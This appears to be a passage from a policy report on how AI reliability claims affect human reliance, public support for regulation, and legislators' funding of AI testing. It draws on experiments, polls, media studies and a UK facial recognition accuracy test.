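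Adding that information may help, but changing what people believe does not always change what they do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which hedged wording lowered trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, the confidence score shown beside each prediction changed how likely people thought the model was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed the prediction. The model's overall accuracy, both stated and observed, affected both trust and behaviour. An overall accuracy figure may therefore influence behaviour more than warnings attached to individual answers.

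Something similar happened with PaperTrail, an interface that shows users how the claims in a model's answer relate to evidence in research papers. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a test in which 26 people said they trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one. Their reliance on the model did not change significantly. The test was small and could have missed a modest effect, but it is a reason not to treat lower trust in a survey as proof that people will check more.

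Records of ordinary use show checking more directly. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. In about three-quarters of them, the user was responding to something checkable, and 28.7% of those responses asked for support or disputed the answer. When a chatbot expressed uncertainty, users were slightly more inclined towards checking than challenging. However, the data are observational, and chatbots presumably hedge more on questions that users would have doubted anyway. The records also exclude any checking users did in another tab.

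Chatbots in these conversations often appealed to authorities that users could not check. Almost 32% of the checkable answers referred to research, experts or another outside source, but only 1.33% included a written web address. Even when a link is real, the source may not support the answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors respond to an AI system's answers when they can see its sources. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors abandoned their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, compared with 2 of the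 25 where they saw no support.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations, so doctors who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. But these doctors had to examine the evidence before deciding, so a failure to look cannot explain their mistakes. Paying for more checks would not have helped much unless the checks were also better at exposing errors (d in the earlier formula).

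In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people, participants said they often verified output that was important to them personally or professionally and usually accepted answers to everyday questions. This roughly fits the value of information. However, the study relied on self-reports, and people would like to believe that they check this way.

### People who rely on machines too little

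However, Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicted better than humans. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In reviewing related work, Yin and colleagues mention a follow-up in which people became more willing to use an algorithm if they could slightly adjust its predictions. They also describe experiments with a simulated production line, in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes.

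Algorithm aversion limits how long a false claim of reliability can last. If one visible error undoes the effect of many successes, a company that exaggerates its system's reliability takes a risk each time somebody uses it. But people have to see the error, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback they could not. A hallucinated legal citation may come to light in court, but people may never notice that a system chose a slightly worse job applicant.

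Algorithm aversion is also far from universal. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave more weight to predictions about matters such as music popularity when they thought an algorithm, rather than a human expert, had made them. Jones and colleagues found the same preference with conversational advice. Participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good track record increased trust in the models more than in the humans.

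Doctors, however, have often left good AI advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which some of 50 doctors had access to GPT-4, but it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 is now very old, and *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help did improve doctors' diagnoses, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

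Under-use was also the more common error in Chanda and colleagues' study. In 171 decisions, the doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right, and in 61 of these the doctor did not adopt the right answer. Doctors gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in only 17 decisions. Making these doctors more suspicious of AI could easily have lowered their overall accuracy. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors were often sceptical of language models because they could not see how the models had gathered support for a diagnosis.

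Some clinical trials have found little harm from automation bias. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of those, the pathologist had adopted an error made by the AI. This sounds reassuring, but the AI was wrong only 120 times. The pathologists therefore suffered this kind of harm in about 10% of the cases where it could have happened. The probability of harm in each use is

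(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that a person adopts wrong advice)

so a better AI can reduce harm even if people become more deferential. If the first factor falls from 10% to 2% while the second rises from 20% to 60%, harm falls from 2% to 1.2%. People are checking less and are better off. They would be worse off only if the AI's accuracy had improved less than they thought, or if its remaining errors were much more serious.

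*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in real clinics were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations that had involved the chatbot with notes from consultations that had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in areas such as diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. This is good evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show how closely they checked those assessments.

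### From a person at a screen to a budget committee

Some of what affects a student in a flight simulator could also affect a legislator deciding how much to spend on AI testing, though their situations are very different. Lower perceived risk is the most plausible candidate because it does not depend on fatigue or on a screen. A committee that accepts a company's claim of a low failure rate will expect a test to prevent less harm, just as the hospital group did. Yin and colleagues showed that a stated figure can change decisions even when nothing else about a model changes. The effect weakened after 20 rounds of experience, which legislators rarely have.

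Their paper also describes an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which the choice was more like a purchase. Subjects chose between pairs of fictitious models for predicting whether criminals would reoffend. They paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less to whether the training data were relevant. An official comparing bids could do the same. But the experiment measured which model people preferred, and someone can choose the model with the best advertised accuracy and still want it independently tested.

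The effect of scarce attention could also carry over to legislatures, on a longer timescale. People in the flight simulator became complacent only when they had other tasks. Legislatures always have other tasks, and a technology that seems to work will tend to drop down their agenda. By the same analogy, staff whose only job is testing AI should be less prone to complacency than the committee that funds them. Half an hour in a simulator is only weakly comparable to a year of politics, but the analogy is a reason to look at who in government has monitoring as a main task.

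People may also check less when checking is harder. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that health workers defer more to AI when its output is harder to corroborate. Few legislators could corroborate a claim about a frontier model themselves, but unlike a doctor with 12 minutes per case, they can call expert witnesses, including the company's competitors and critics.

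The workload and time pressure of a single decision do not carry over to committees, which take months and have staff to read documents for them. Even for individuals, time pressure only partly explains overreliance on machines. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and AI advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was the same with and without time pressure, although the errors were larger under pressure.

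The burden of checking also falls on different people. A doctor who checks an AI's answer gives up their own time, while a committee spends public money and may win credit for being careful. Its members could vote for more testing even if they believed every claim they had heard, or doubt every claim and still vote for less because the money would come from a programme their constituents prefer.

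Committees may also lack the prompt feedback that taught the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment to distrust a bad adviser. A committee that cuts a testing budget may wait years for comparable feedback, some of which would have come from the tests it cut. A mistaken belief that a system is reliable could therefore last longer in a legislature than in a laboratory, unless failures in use are obvious enough to make up for the missing test results.

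There is little evidence about groups. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent it. This may not apply to committees, because members of a team usually share a goal, while a committee may include people who would gain politically from exposing a false claim. A more direct experiment would give budget officials descriptions of an AI system that differ only in the accuracy figure, and ask them to divide a fixed sum between buying the system and testing it. If the figure changed how they divided the money, the researchers could then let some officials watch the system make a mistake and measure how much of the effect remained.

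## Do reassuring claims lower public support for government oversight?

If claims of AI reliability reassure the public, legislators could cut testing budgets without losing votes, even if they don't believe the claims themselves. The closest experiments come from environmental policy, and they tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for stricter laws. Some found that it does, while others found little effect or a slight increase in support. In surveys about AI, people who trust the technology tend to be less keen to restrict it, yet large majorities want someone other than the developer to test it. It is much less clear whether they would pay for the tests.

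### When every company joins in

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict laws by making modest improvements of their own. In their experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials rated their support for a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about steps companies could take voluntarily and rated the law again.

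The voluntary steps differed in how much each company did, such as making its plastic containers from 30% or 70% recycled material, and in whether half or all of the companies took part. Modest steps lowered support for strict laws in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of how much voluntary action by companies could affect political outcomes on regulation. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of simulated cases when companies took no voluntary action, 16% when every company took undemanding steps, and 4% when every company took demanding steps. The undemanding steps therefore had about four-fifths of the effect of the demanding ones.

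These percentages are shares of simulated cases, not of people, and a moderate change in opinion can reverse the result in many close cases. For example, if support averaged 53% across cases, with a standard deviation of 6 points, it would exceed 50% in about 69% of them. If the average fell by 9 points, it would do so in only 16%.

People's preference for breadth is hard to justify by results. Suppose all companies are the same size, and those that don't take part use no recycled plastic. The industry average is 35% if half the companies reach 70% recycled plastic, and 30% if all of them reach 30%. The narrow effort would use slightly more recycled plastic, yet only the broad one did much to weaken support for regulation.

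Malhotra suggests that people may see action by a whole industry as a substitute for a law, since a law would also bind every company. It may also be easier to judge how many companies are taking part than how much they are promising. "All companies" is easy to understand, but few people know whether 30% recycled plastic is a lot. AI safety pledges are also hard to judge, because most people can't tell a demanding evaluation from an easy one.

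### Why other experiments found less

Kim, Macey and Underhill's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* reports two experiments, with more than 2,800 Americans, on how real companies' efforts affect support for regulation. (ESG, for "environmental, social and governance", is a common label for corporate social policies.) In one experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company more persuasive when it took a position on the law.

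Kim and colleagues' other experiment concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. They chose this issue because opinions on it should be easier to change, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points out of 100, or a seventh of a standard deviation. The text also included support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, which may by itself have raised participants' support for regulation.

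Two opposing effects seem to have nearly cancelled each other out. Participants who read about Walmart were more likely to think a solution was already under way, which was associated with lower support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support.

Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra's test of industry-wide action and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had noticed the companies' efforts, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result. This only weakly replicates the main evidence for crowding out. However, the replication covered only the general public, so activists and officials may still respond as they did in the original experiments.

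Support can also rise or fall depending on how the proposed law compares with what companies already do. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of support for laws that would make company practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs compulsory. In these studies, a company's announcement could increase support for such a law, though the effect depended on people's politics. A company that sells only cage-free eggs has shown that a cage-free rule is workable, but one that uses 30% recycled plastic has not shown that anyone can manage without plastic packaging.

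If reassurance lowers support for regulation, discrediting it should raise support again. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults with a simple model of demand for regulation:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

In this model, the more people think companies are already doing, the less they expect further regulation to achieve and the more each further improvement costs. Both effects reduce demand for regulation. An accusation of greenwashing, which means exaggerating one's environmental record, should make people think companies are doing less, and therefore raise demand for regulation.

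Some participants read a neutral text, and others read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic or by car importers to reduce emissions. A third group read the companies' claims and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. This group's belief in the effectiveness of voluntary action was 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of the neutral-text group, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for laws to reduce plastic products or petrol and diesel cars.

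Kolcava also asked whether companies should have to report publicly on what they were doing, which is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring support for verification. The group that read the accusation was 0.16 points more supportive than the group that read only the companies' claims, a small difference that was significant only at the 10% level. For car importers, the difference was 0.27 points.

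People on the left and right responded differently, which the averages don't show. On the left, the companies' claims reduced support for government action, and the accusation did not raise it above the level in the neutral group. On the right, the claims alone had no significant effect, but the accusation tended to raise support. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, apparently Dana and Nadler's, in which corporate commitments also raised support most among conservatives. The difference may be partly because people on the left start with high support, which leaves more room for it to fall. A national average could therefore stay the same while reassurance weakened support among the people most likely to campaign for oversight.

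### From environmental pledges to AI claims

Many AI companies have made voluntary commitments, but their follow-through varies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments the White House announced in 2023. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%, and only five companies received credit for reporting safety evaluations. If people judge AI pledges as Malhotra's participants judged environmental ones, the list of signatories would reassure them more than it should.

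But a reliability claim could reduce support for regulation more than a pledge would. A company that pledges to cut plastic waste admits there is a problem and suggests that companies can do something about it. A company that says its AI system is already safe implies that little is left to fix, and gives no sign that it would accept regulation. Its claim therefore lacks the effect that offset crowding out in the Walmart experiment. A published test result may work more like the cage-free eggs, because it shows that testing is practical and could make a law requiring tests look reasonable.

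The closest AI experiment tested human-like descriptions of AI rather than reassuring claims. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half of the texts described the systems in human terms, for example by referring to how they "think", and half avoided such terms. A smaller group read about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers kept data from 815 people, whom they asked before and after reading how far testing can do things such as remove an AI system's flaws and prevent harm.

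Human-like wording had no detectable effect on belief in testing. The data were about eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. But among people who read about catastrophic risks, belief in testing fell by 0.32 on a five-point scale. The questions before and after the reading differed, so the other groups are a better comparison than the earlier scores. Belief in testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27 in those groups, so the fall relative to them was about half a point.

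Frightening people about AI may not make them want more testing. A warning can make a test seem more valuable because defects seem more likely and more serious. But the people who read the warnings also seemed to doubt that a test would catch a defect, which makes it seem less valuable. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and tests are useless may prefer a ban to a testing budget. Hou and colleagues did not ask about bans or testing budgets, so the net effect of the warnings is unknown.

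Other AI experiments have varied reassurance more directly but did not measure support for government oversight. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy that labelled AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" and found no overall effect on people's judgements of the product. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working for a company whose largest model they believed to have subjective experience. Information about whether the company had safeguards accounted for about 12% of the variation in support for the project. But people who support a project because it has safeguards may still want those safeguards inspected.

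No published experiment appears to have varied a claim about an AI system's reliability and then measured support for a testing budget. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, but it would need a large sample. An 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the Walmart result, a seventh of a standard deviation, requires about 770 people in each group. The four main groups in Hou's experiment had between 162 and 191 people each.

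### Do people who trust AI companies want less regulation?

Surveys can show whether trust and support for regulation are correlated, but not whether one causes the other. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. One of its three questions about trust in AI companies was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, which is about the strongest reliability claim a company could make.

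| One standard deviation more of | Change in support for slowing AI development | Change in support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |

The changes are also in standard deviations. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, the link between trust in AI and support for both policies weakened by about half. The link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI also halved, and the link with support for bans disappeared. This would happen if trust reduces support for regulation partly by making AI seem less dangerous, but also if people who fear AI come to distrust the companies that make it.

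Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, seem to contradict this result. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, but trust in technology firms had no significant link with agreement. However, this analysis held perceived risk constant, which would hide the effect of company claims if they work by making AI seem less risky.

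The two surveys also asked about different policies. Someone who trusts OpenAI could oppose a ban on advanced AI and still think the industry needs rules, though they might want the industry to write them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a 2024 study by David and colleagues in which Americans with more trust in technology corporations preferred more corporate self-regulation.

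Even people who are enthusiastic about AI seldom want less regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey from February and March, 83% of people with a very negative view of AI said that the government had done too little to regulate it. Among those with a very positive view, 43% said too little, 53% said about the right amount and only 4% said too much. The very positive group had just 84 people, so the 43% has a margin of error of at least 11 points. But if reliability claims turned every sceptic into an enthusiast, people would probably be satisfied with existing rules rather than want them repealed. That satisfaction could still reduce support for a testing budget that needs to grow.

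Heavy users of AI were also a little less likely than non-users to want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from June and July, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said that the government had done too little. Using AI may reassure people, or people who worry about AI may avoid it.

### Support for tests and support for paying for them

Public support for testing AI is high, although the figure depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

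| Policy | Support | Opposed, or preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Formal safety review rather than relying mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 20% |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government rather than by companies | 62% | 24% |
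| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

Most voters in the poll chose the government to lead on standards, even though the question included the argument that AI companies understand the technology best. All respondents saw that argument, so the poll can't show how many people it persuaded.

Government testing for national security risks was the least popular policy in the table, although it is the closest to what a public testing body does. The question included a warning about too much government influence over private companies (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). Republicans supported the testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, perhaps because a Republican administration would run it. People may oppose a testing budget because they distrust the government that would spend it, even if they trust AI companies no more than before.

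Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct AI safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 89% wanted companies to disclose their test results. Only 9% thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they were meant mainly to benefit the companies. That scepticism probably limits how much companies' own claims can reassure people.

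An industry-wide safety standard, even a weak one, could reduce demand for public oversight more than any one company's assurances. Gallup found that only 16% of Americans would let each company set its own rules, but 53% thought companies should work together on shared rules, nearly as many as the 54% who wanted the government to make them. Malhotra's experiments found a similar preference for breadth.

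Outside the United States, the preference for government is less consistent. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Overall, proposals that put safety before innovation had an advantage of 12 percentage points, while those that favored government over company control had an advantage of only about 3. Brazilians slightly preferred company self-regulation. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred government control more strongly than others did, but put less weight on safety. Officials who set budgets are probably more like this group than like the average voter.

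People can support a rule without supporting public spending on it. A law can require tests and make developers pay for them, leaving the government to pay only for enforcement. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorising the federal AI testing office. But Congress normally authorises an office and funds it in separate votes, so a legislator could satisfy these voters and still leave the office short of staff. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports strong support in political battlegrounds for a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. This is closer to a question about spending because an agency needs a budget, but it is easier to support an agency than to decide what to cut to pay for it.

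Polls about rules may also miss the effect of reliability claims because people can answer them without paying for anything. The hospital group in the earlier example dropped its test when advertising made the test seem worth less than its price, but it would still have wanted the test if someone else had been paying. Similarly, a voter who expects AI companies to pay for testing can believe most of what they say and still tell a pollster that testing should be mandatory.

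A more useful poll would tell respondents the price and who would pay it, and show a reliability claim to a random half of them. Their answers would probably depend on how the pollster expressed the price, because a testing budget of $50 million a year sounds more expensive than the equivalent, about 15 cents per American.

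## How do reliability claims reach the people who set budgets?

A reliability claim can influence a budget without persuading any voters. Legislators may read it in the news, hear it from an expert adviser, or get it from officials who want to buy the system. At each step, somebody can drop the claim's conditions, such as the setting at which the system passed its test. Researchers have studied the early steps in some detail, but almost none have followed a claim as far as a budget vote.

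### What the news passes on

Journalists get much of their AI news from companies that sell AI. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes eight months of reporting in six British outlets, which researchers analysed in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was about six times as many as relied on government sources.

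*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Reporters tended to call company insiders "AI experts", while one article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

Coverage that relies heavily on company sources is not always favourable. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to classify 8,924 AI articles from 12 English-language news organisations, published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But 41% of a sample of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so AI coverage was less negative than other news. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026)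 found that the tone in three prominent American dailies was mostly cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

A cautious article can still contain a reliability claim. For example, a story about AI destroying jobs implies that AI can do them. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by Magalhães and Smit, who found that newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil presented AI as inevitable. Readers of such coverage may worry a great deal about AI without questioning whether it works.

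The reliance on company voices does not seem to have weakened since. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by CARMA, which sells media monitoring to companies, covers 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 2025. CARMA rated 57% of the coverage positive, with peaks around events such as model launches. Chief executives made up 43% of the main commentators. CARMA's *Why your AI Messaging is losing its Audience* put their share at nearly half by 2026. CARMA had also widened its research from 37 countries and territories to 45, which could explain the rise. Its survey of the public found that chief executives were among the least trusted sources on AI and academics were the most trusted. A company's claim should therefore carry more weight when an academic repeats it.

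None of these studies counted how often a story about a test result also gave the test's limits. The closest figures are in AuntMinnie's *AI in radiology receives more positive coverage in U.S. news media*, which covers an analysis of 379 American articles published between 1998 and 2023. Of these articles, 76% described benefits of AI, 46% mentioned potential risks, and 68% neither quoted nor interviewed a radiologist. The risks included job losses and data sharing, so the 46% figure may overstate how often readers learned about a test's weaknesses.

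People also repeat unfavourable figures without their conditions. In 2025, many outlets reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing. Robert Wiblin checked the underlying MIT report and found that 80% of the surveyed companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of the companies that had, a quarter reported success within six months, by a very demanding definition. That quarter is 5% of all the companies surveyed, so the 95% apparently included every company that had never tried. Careless reporting could make a committee too doubtful about AI as easily as too trusting.

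There is little evidence on how this coverage changes readers' views about testing. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, reading about catastrophic risks lowered people's belief that tests work. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied whether 2,142 Americans read a positive or negative account of AI's environmental effects, then asked them about policy. Those results may not apply to coverage of reliability, because someone can believe that AI uses too much energy and also that it works perfectly.

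### What lawmakers do with information

In late 2021, two political scientists working with an AI think tank emailed all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators to see what kind of information about AI would interest them (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only introduced the think tank. Each version also emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

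The researchers recorded who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had responded, a 34% increase would bring that to 13.4%, or about one more office in every 30.

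A click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote on a budget. The person who clicked could have been an aide, could have disagreed with what they read, and may have had no influence over appropriations. None of the emails claimed that an AI system was reliable. They also arrived a year before ChatGPT, when messages about AI were more unusual for legislators. Still, if stories attract as much attention as expert information, legislators may notice a company's anecdote about a patient saved by AI, or a critic's anecdote about a wrongful arrest, as readily as a careful test report.

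Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, and they presumably had the least experience for judging a claim. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, which is more encouraging because their members have people who can check what they are told.

Other experiments have studied decisions closer to a vote, though not on AI. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen members of a state legislature received research on pending proposals. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, examines how staff briefings, group discussions and cues from colleagues affect the positions legislators take on bills, though taking a position does not appropriate money. Cues matter here because a company may need to convince only the few members whom others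 follow on technology.

Party loyalty could also outweigh information. *How new issues become polarized* examines whether AI policy in the states is losing its early bipartisan character. It draws on four case studies and a survey of 129 legislators, fewer than 2% of the national total. If AI becomes a partisan issue, legislators may vote with their party on a testing budget, whatever they think of the technology.

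### How much proof should come first?

Legislators who believe AI mostly works may ask its critics for proof of harm before acting. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and others urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to reject an AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of the catastrophic harms it addressed. Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

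*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from being gathered. Companies choose what to disclose and gain little by publishing bad results. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them have taken money from the industry. The paper also points out that tobacco companies called for more research to delay regulation. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) makes a similar case but accepts that the comparison with tobacco has limits, since some leading figures in AI openly discuss the risks of their own companies' technology.

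The opposing view is that rules made without evidence waste money on the wrong problems. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to wait until they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. On this view, a government that tests whether a chatbot will reveal something any search engine can find is paying to study an old risk. Hartley, in *AI regulation is coming to your state*, complains that regulation signals seriousness but does not reliably improve outcomes for workers.

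Public money can go to the wrong tests. Casper and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A government that had paid for those benchmarks would have learned little about safety.

Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing rules that limit what a company can make, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how it works, such as a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying the first kind of rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt the second kind sooner. Their 15 proposals include government institutes that evaluate AI, independent risk assessments and incident reports. If such rules cover too many companies, some will do unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues consider that cost negligible, though companies that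 have to pay engineers to do the paperwork may disagree.

The two sides are closer on testing than on bans. Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose article Casper and colleagues criticise most, demand strong evidence only for "highly committal policy". They also call for evaluation and monitoring, but don't give regulators a particular role. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Legislators who took the article as purely academic advice would probably have trusted it more than the same advice from Meta, though the ties don't make its argument wrong.

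Refusing to fund tests until somebody proves harm is harder to defend, because without tests that proof may never appear. Suppose nobody tests the hospital group's system, and any defect has only a 5% chance of being noticed within a year. A year in which nobody notices a defect should then lower the estimated chance of one from 10% to about 9.5%, whereas passing the test would lower it to 2.2%. Similarly, a lack of reported side effects is weak evidence that a drug is safe if no trial has looked for them.

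### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police use cameras to scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with those on a watchlist. Officers receive an alert when the similarity between a passer-by's face and one on the list exceeds a threshold, which the police can adjust. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false alerts.

In August 2021, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave London's Metropolitan Police money to test the technology's accuracy and fairness. The National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, won the contract. The laboratory was independent of NEC, the Japanese company that makes the software, but the police forces that commissioned the work were already using it.

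*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test. Volunteers walked past police cameras about 4,000 times during five deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. NPL then replayed the video against a watchlist that included 178,000 images of other people and counted how often the software mistook a volunteer for one of them.

| Threshold | Volunteers on the watchlist recognised | Asian, Black and white volunteers with a false match | Expected false alerts with a watchlist of 10,000 |
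|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0, 0, 0 | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0, 1, 0 | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2, 4, 0 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4, 11, 0 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8, 22, 3 | 1 in 1,500 |

With adjusted face-detection settings, the software recognised 89% of volunteers at its default threshold of 0.60 and gave a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by. An earlier version had recognised 72% and given a false alert for about 1 in 1,000. Mansfield judged the system equitable by gender and ethnicity at 0.60 and recommended that police set the threshold at 0.60 or higher where possible.

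NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups, which is weaker than showing that there was none. At 0.60, the software falsely matched only six volunteers in the table, too few for a precise comparison. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false match were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. A similar imbalance could exist at 0.60 without a test of this size detecting it.

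The police summary of the results, in Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), was fairly careful about ethnicity. It reported that demographic differences were not statistically significant at some settings. But it did not mention that, at a setting of 0.60, the software recognised 84% of volunteers under 21 and 93% of those over 42, and that both groups differed significantly from the rest. Mansfield attributed the younger group's result partly to a crowded street, where taller people hid shorter ones from the camera.

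Police had paused live facial recognition before the study. The Met said the results gave it the confidence to resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the independent testing but wanted more work on fairness, transparency and accountability. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, later argued that the study did not support the Met's claims that its system was free of bias, as reported in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

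After defeating a legal challenge to its use of the technology in April 2026, the Met repeated that NPL had found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds it used, according to The Record. Its commissioner added that cameras had captured more than 3 million faces in 2025 and triggered 12 false alerts, or one in 250,000. The test's rate of 1 in 6,000 would have produced about 500, so the Met was probably using a stricter threshold or smaller watchlists. This is a very good record, but 12 false alerts are too few to show whether they fall equally on different ethnic groups.

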